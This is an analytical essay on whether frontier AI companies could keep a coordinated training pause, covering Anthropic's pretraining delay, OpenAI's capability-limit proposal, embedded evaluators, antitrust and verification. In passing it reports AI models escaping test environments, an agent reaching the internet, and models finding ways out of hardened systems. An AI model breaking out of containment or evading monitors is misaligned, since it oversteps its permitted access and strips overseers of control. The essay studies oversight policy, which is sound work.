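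The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord for checking whether a company keeps its word, but the auditor assesses safety controls, so a company could pass every audit while training as fast as it liked. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, with its most advanced training still paused, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

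### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

At the end of November, Amodei followed his September essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because it would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. Instead of a pause, he proposes that Congress legislate on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and the general pace of development.

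Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives the terms of the two main ones:

- It put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then.
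- It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but said that Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

A 60- or 90-day wait could restrict a company's research much more than a 14-day wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a company finishes a new frontier model every ten weeks. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would have to use the previous model for a fifth of the time. With a 60-day wait, they would have to use it about 86% of the time, and with a 90-day wait they could never use the newest model for this work, because its successor would arrive before the wait ended. The 14-day wait prevents a company from immediately using a new model to work on the next one, as Amodei says, but it probably slows the whole cycle only a little.

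The pretraining delay looks like a bigger sacrifice. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident prompted it, and that it had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. The company had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The size of the sacrifice is hard to measure because Anthropic does not seem to have published its original schedule, and the public learned of the change only at the end of the month in which pretraining was due to begin. Outside evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, were working with the company by then and may have been better able to judge.

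Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had listed its shares earlier that month at $83, and they had dipped below that price the week before. In early trading on 30 November they were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons and investors may have thought that six weeks would make little difference to profits. Still, it offers some reassurance to companies that fear their share price would fall immediately if they announced a delay.

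Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is unpersuaded by Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he answers that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes does not.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

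Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. This would give companies a common number to compare, unlike a general call to slow down. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal itself, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

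### No joint halt so far

As of 5 December 2026, the frontier developers have not jointly halted work. Every stop in 2026 was one company's decision about its own work, and most followed an incident.

| What stopped | Reason | Length | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | 18 August |
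| Anthropic: non-essential training | Models escaping from test environments | Unclear | By late September |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | 11 days | Five days after it began; 22 days after it ended |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about its behaviour | Unclear | 28 September |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Precaution, with no incident | At least six weeks | 30 November |

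A company whose models are breaking into other people's computers has good reasons to pause and repair its systems whatever its rivals do, much as Berg had reason to drop his tumour-virus experiment in 1971. OpenAI's two training pauses therefore show that a frontier developer can stop expensive work at short notice, but not that it would do so to keep a promise to a competitor.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence of restraint, because on Amodei's account nothing had gone wrong. But it did not depend on what anyone else did, and Anthropic could end it without breaking an agreement with another company. In a joint moratorium, several developers agree to stop the same work over the same period, each partly because the others have agreed too. The recombinant DNA and bird flu pauses were both of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have had training on hold at the same time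 in September, but they had stopped different work for separate reasons.

Companies also kept introducing new models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it disclosed its delay. Google DeepMind, whose chair had endorsed Amodei's essay, does not appear to have announced a pause of its own. It released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted was its fourth model in seven weeks.

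## Whether the conditions for restraint exist among AI developers

The moratoria that held best were backed by an institution that could withhold funding or publication, such as the NIH in 1974. AI companies raise their own money and don't need a journal's approval, so it is harder to say who could stop them.

### Who could say no

The US government is the obvious candidate, but in 2026 the White House has mostly wanted the companies to keep going. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with the profit motive and foreign competition. That may change. 樊 (2026), in *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, points out that Anthropic delayed its next model as Democrats were regaining control of Congress. Regulators may also have more power than they use. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal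 Trade Commission, thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm, according to Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Whoever controls the supply of chips could in principle stop almost any AI developer. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. The United States uses this control to hold back Chinese companies, but chipmakers have little reason to refuse their best American customers, and nobody has asked them to.

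Investors and customers have weaker reasons to insist on restraint. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning it announced its delay, so investors may tolerate a short one, but the rise doesn't show that they would demand one. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested to the Associated Press that people could judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. Customers might then reward caution. But unlike airline passengers, who hear about crashes, most customers don't know what a company is training.

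### A few leaders with others close behind

Only a handful of companies lead the field, about as few as the groups that could have broken the bird flu pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Some of the best Chinese models are free to download, so other companies can build on them even if the original developer stops.

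This lead limits how far Amodei is willing to slow down. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which implies that democracies can't delay by more than their lead. If Chinese companies are nine months behind and keep their pace while American ones go half as fast, the lead disappears after 18 months, and by then the Americans have gained nine extra months. In September, however, Amodei wanted an extra year or two. By his own figures, the American lead would cover one year at best, so his plan needs either China's cooperation or a larger lead.

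Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that China would carry on at the same speed. Chinese developers can learn from American products and papers, so they might slow down too if there were less to learn from. *Against racing to AGI* went further and argued that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Each company can also make its own estimate of the lead over China, so one that wants to go faster can always say that China is close.

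ABC News describes several agreements with China that Amodei thinks are possible. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. That comparison seems too hopeful, because satellites could photograph missile silos but can't show how fast a model is improving.

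### Why competition law gets in the way

American companies would also have a legal problem if they agreed to slow down together. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The main American antitrust law is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to hold back better products, customers lose the benefits of competition. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court rejected this defence because competitors cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that jointly delayed training for safety would be making a similar argument.

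Shared safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law, since they can improve products without limiting how many a company makes or when. Altman told the AP that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He and Amodei could both be right, because most safety work doesn't require rivals to agree on how fast to develop AI. The law mainly obstructs agreements on pace, and Congress could remove that obstacle by granting an exemption or by limiting the pace itself.

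David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. His challenge is a reasonable test of whether the companies mean what they say, and both have since stopped some work on their own. The law does not prevent a company from slowing down alone, so the companies cannot cite it as a reason to refuse. A better reason is that a company a few months ahead would soon lose its lead, while its rivals continued the work it thought dangerous. That reason justifies refusing a long halt more than a short one.

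### What outsiders can see

Biologists had to publish a discovery to get credit for it, but an AI company can benefit greatly from a model it keeps secret, because its staff can use the model to write code, run experiments and build the next one. In the payoff model, the share of the gain that depends on disclosure is therefore small, so a company can gain a lot from a hidden breach.

Anthropic has used models internally that it never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR received the dates on which unreleased models became available to most employees. Someone who followed only Anthropic's product launches would not have known about these models.

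Such models seem valuable. Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, though METR treated this as very loose evidence.

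Official statements can also mislead without being false. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of the report, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public learned of the difference between the versions only because METR had read both.

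There are still several ways a secret breach could come out:

- **Leaks and resignations.** An Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning about the dangers of AI, and reporters often learn what executives tell their staff. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and such people might well object if the company broke a promise. They also have a lot to lose. Karpf has seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year.
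- **Staff who change companies.** Rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, according to Karpf, and anyone who moves takes knowledge along. But a new employer that learns of a breach this way may prefer to copy it quietly.
- **Product releases.** A suspiciously good model soon after a pause would raise questions, as the San Francisco insulin result did. But a release shows what a model can do and not when the company trained it.
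- **Data centres.** The largest are hard to hide because of their size and their demand for electricity. Outsiders could therefore check a promise not to build more of them. They would find it much harder to check a promise not to train, since a company can use the same chips to serve customers.

These routes would probably expose a long breach by a large company eventually, but they are less likely to expose one that lasts only six weeks. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, a rival that learns of a breach after half a year is too late to respond.

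It's also unclear what a company would lose if others found out that it had secretly broken a moratorium. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its 2023 promise to pause, and nine months later it sold shares to the public. This suggests that investors don't punish a company much for changing its mind about safety, though abandoning a promise openly is much less serious than breaking it in secret.

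### What embedded evaluators have been given

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

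Before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That exercise covered only one month. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further, but neither Google nor Meta appears to have hosted an evaluator continuously.

Anthropic's arrangement is more generous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. METR's first study was still fairly small, with about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates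 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, though Brinsa says the access it did get exceeded METR's expectations.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with four organisations. Each of these arrangements, like METR's study at Anthropic, is narrower in scope than the word "embedded" may suggest.

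| Evaluator and company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Access only to agreed material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
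| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | First phase covers one run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable. In the six-week pilot, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the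 assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems fair in crediting OpenAI for choosing good evaluators when nobody was forcing it to, but not for keeping Altman's promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the present limits may be temporary.

### Whether an evaluator could expose a broken pause

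Amodei wants evaluators to check whether companies keep their commitments, which would be the beginning of a verification regime. But none of the five arrangements in the table is specifically meant to establish whether a company has stopped training. METR could add this to its work at Anthropic fairly easily, since it has already examined data on how much computing power the company uses for training. It would be harder for Apollo and Transluce, because an evaluator who is allowed to look at only one training run can't rule out a second.

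Reporting a breach could be harder than finding it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them. It gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information, which would include the news that it had started a forbidden training run. Transluce has a similar problem, because it is not allowed to publish about internal-only models, and a secretly trained model would be one. It could still tell the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive its full report.

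METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

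Checking whether companies have paused requires them to disclose much less than a study of research speed would. They could agree in advance that an evaluator may always publish a yes-or-no answer on whether the covered work has stopped. That answer would reveal few secrets, and if a company refused to agree, that would also be informative.

Karpf doubts that any such arrangement can work without the force of law. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks AI evaluators will end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He expects that they will either be paid far less than the people they assess and eventually apply to join them, or depend on the industry's backers for their salaries.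 He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

Part of this criticism is mistaken. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, apart from free use of the company's models, and Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic, which a mere supporter of the company would be unlikely to do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

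Karpf's point about authority is much stronger. An evaluator can embarrass a company but can't fine it or stop a training run. A company that planned to break a promise could first end the evaluator's contract, though that would at least alert everyone else. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, which might address some of these objections if a government agreed.

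For now, outsiders could partly verify a promise by Anthropic to stop training. They could verify less of the same promise from OpenAI, and would have to take one from Google, Meta or xAI mostly on trust. A joint pause would therefore be only as credible as the promise of the least open company in it.

### What waiting costs, and what would end it

An AI company loses more from a pause than most biologists did. Karpf notes that Anthropic has made a profit for two quarters in a row and was expected to tell investors that it saw over $30 trillion in potential revenue. Investors who believe even a small part of that estimate will not want to wait long. The company also has to keep paying for chips and buildings during a pause, even if it finds other uses for some of them.

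Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". If its nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. A pause also loses more progress as research speeds up. At double the old pace, a company that stops for six weeks gives up what used to be twelve weeks of progress. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace, in which case the loss would be about eight or eighteen weeks. A joint pause, however, would leave every company roughly where it was relative to the others, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting coordination.

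Nobody has agreed on what evidence should end such a pause. Anthropic will start training in January if it is satisfied with its own security and alignment. If several companies used that standard, they would likely disagree about when to resume, because the company that had fallen behind would tend to be satisfied first. METR's review suggests that even careful people with good access can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

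The biologists at Asilomar could use containment to study the risk more safely. AI companies have a rough equivalent in isolated computers, but models, unlike bacteria, can search for weaknesses in their containment. OpenAI's models found ways out of hardened systems when asked to test them. Researchers can also experiment on smaller models, which are safer, but this may be because they lack the abilities that people are worried about. A fixed date for ending a pause would be easier to agree on than a test, and the recombinant DNA pause did well enough with a conference date.

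### What "slower" would forbid

Berg's letter named two types of experiment, but "slow down" doesn't specify any activity, so a company can stop one while continuing others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, not to all its research and development. The company can still improve its existing models during the delay.

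A limit on the speed of progress would be nearly impossible to apply at present. METR had unusual access to Anthropic and still could not measure its pace precisely. On one composite of many benchmarks, scores had risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The best estimate was a factor of 1.9, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 up to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If companies had promised not to exceed 1.5 times the earlier rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was keeping its promise.

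The 14-day wait before using a new model to build its successor is clearer, and an evaluator could check compliance against records of which models the staff used. As 樊 describes the rule, the 14 days start when training is complete, so it is not entirely clear whether the rule covers versions of the model that the company saves and uses before then.

A ban on starting any pretraining run above a certain size before a certain date would come closest to Berg's list. It would be easy to understand, but companies could still make progress with better algorithms or more reinforcement learning. Extending the ban to those methods would make it harder to tell what it forbade.

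### Fear of regulation and fear of AI

Fear of legislation did little to make scientists keep their promises, and it may do even less with AI developers, because some of them are asking for laws. Karpf thinks Anthropic wants only rules that favour it, since it already does much of what it would require of others. If so, Anthropic has a reason to be seen keeping its promises until a law passes, but less reason to fear the law.

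Shared fear of the hazard looks more promising as a basis for restraint than it did in the biological cases. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all said publicly that development should slow down. If each believes that the danger is large and that the others believe it too, their companies may be in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But not everyone in the industry agrees. Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement only four days after Amodei's first essay. Amodei also mostly fears models that do not exist yet. A company deciding whether to do one more training run may reasonably think that run is safe, as Pollack suspected he would have thought about his own experiments.

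### How far the Asilomar comparison goes

Some people working on AI safety have taken Asilomar as a model. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference there, and the resulting principles included cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety. The comparison is apt in some respects, because in both cases people at the front of a field warned about their own work before anyone had shown that it would cause a disaster, and some of them had a good deal to gain from continuing.

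Martin Rees's worry about competition and commercial pressure is a reason to think the comparison with Asilomar is misleading, because AI companies face much more of both than biologists did in 1974. Karpf's complaint that the industry should not police itself resembles the criticism by Krimsky and other historians that the scientists at Asilomar decided among themselves what the problem was. On this view, the comparison is accurate, but Asilomar is a poor model for AI developers.

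The biotechnology firms that came after Asilomar are probably a better comparison for judging whether AI companies would keep a promise. Like AI companies, those firms had their own money and trade secrets, and there is little evidence that any but the better-known ones followed the NIH guidelines.
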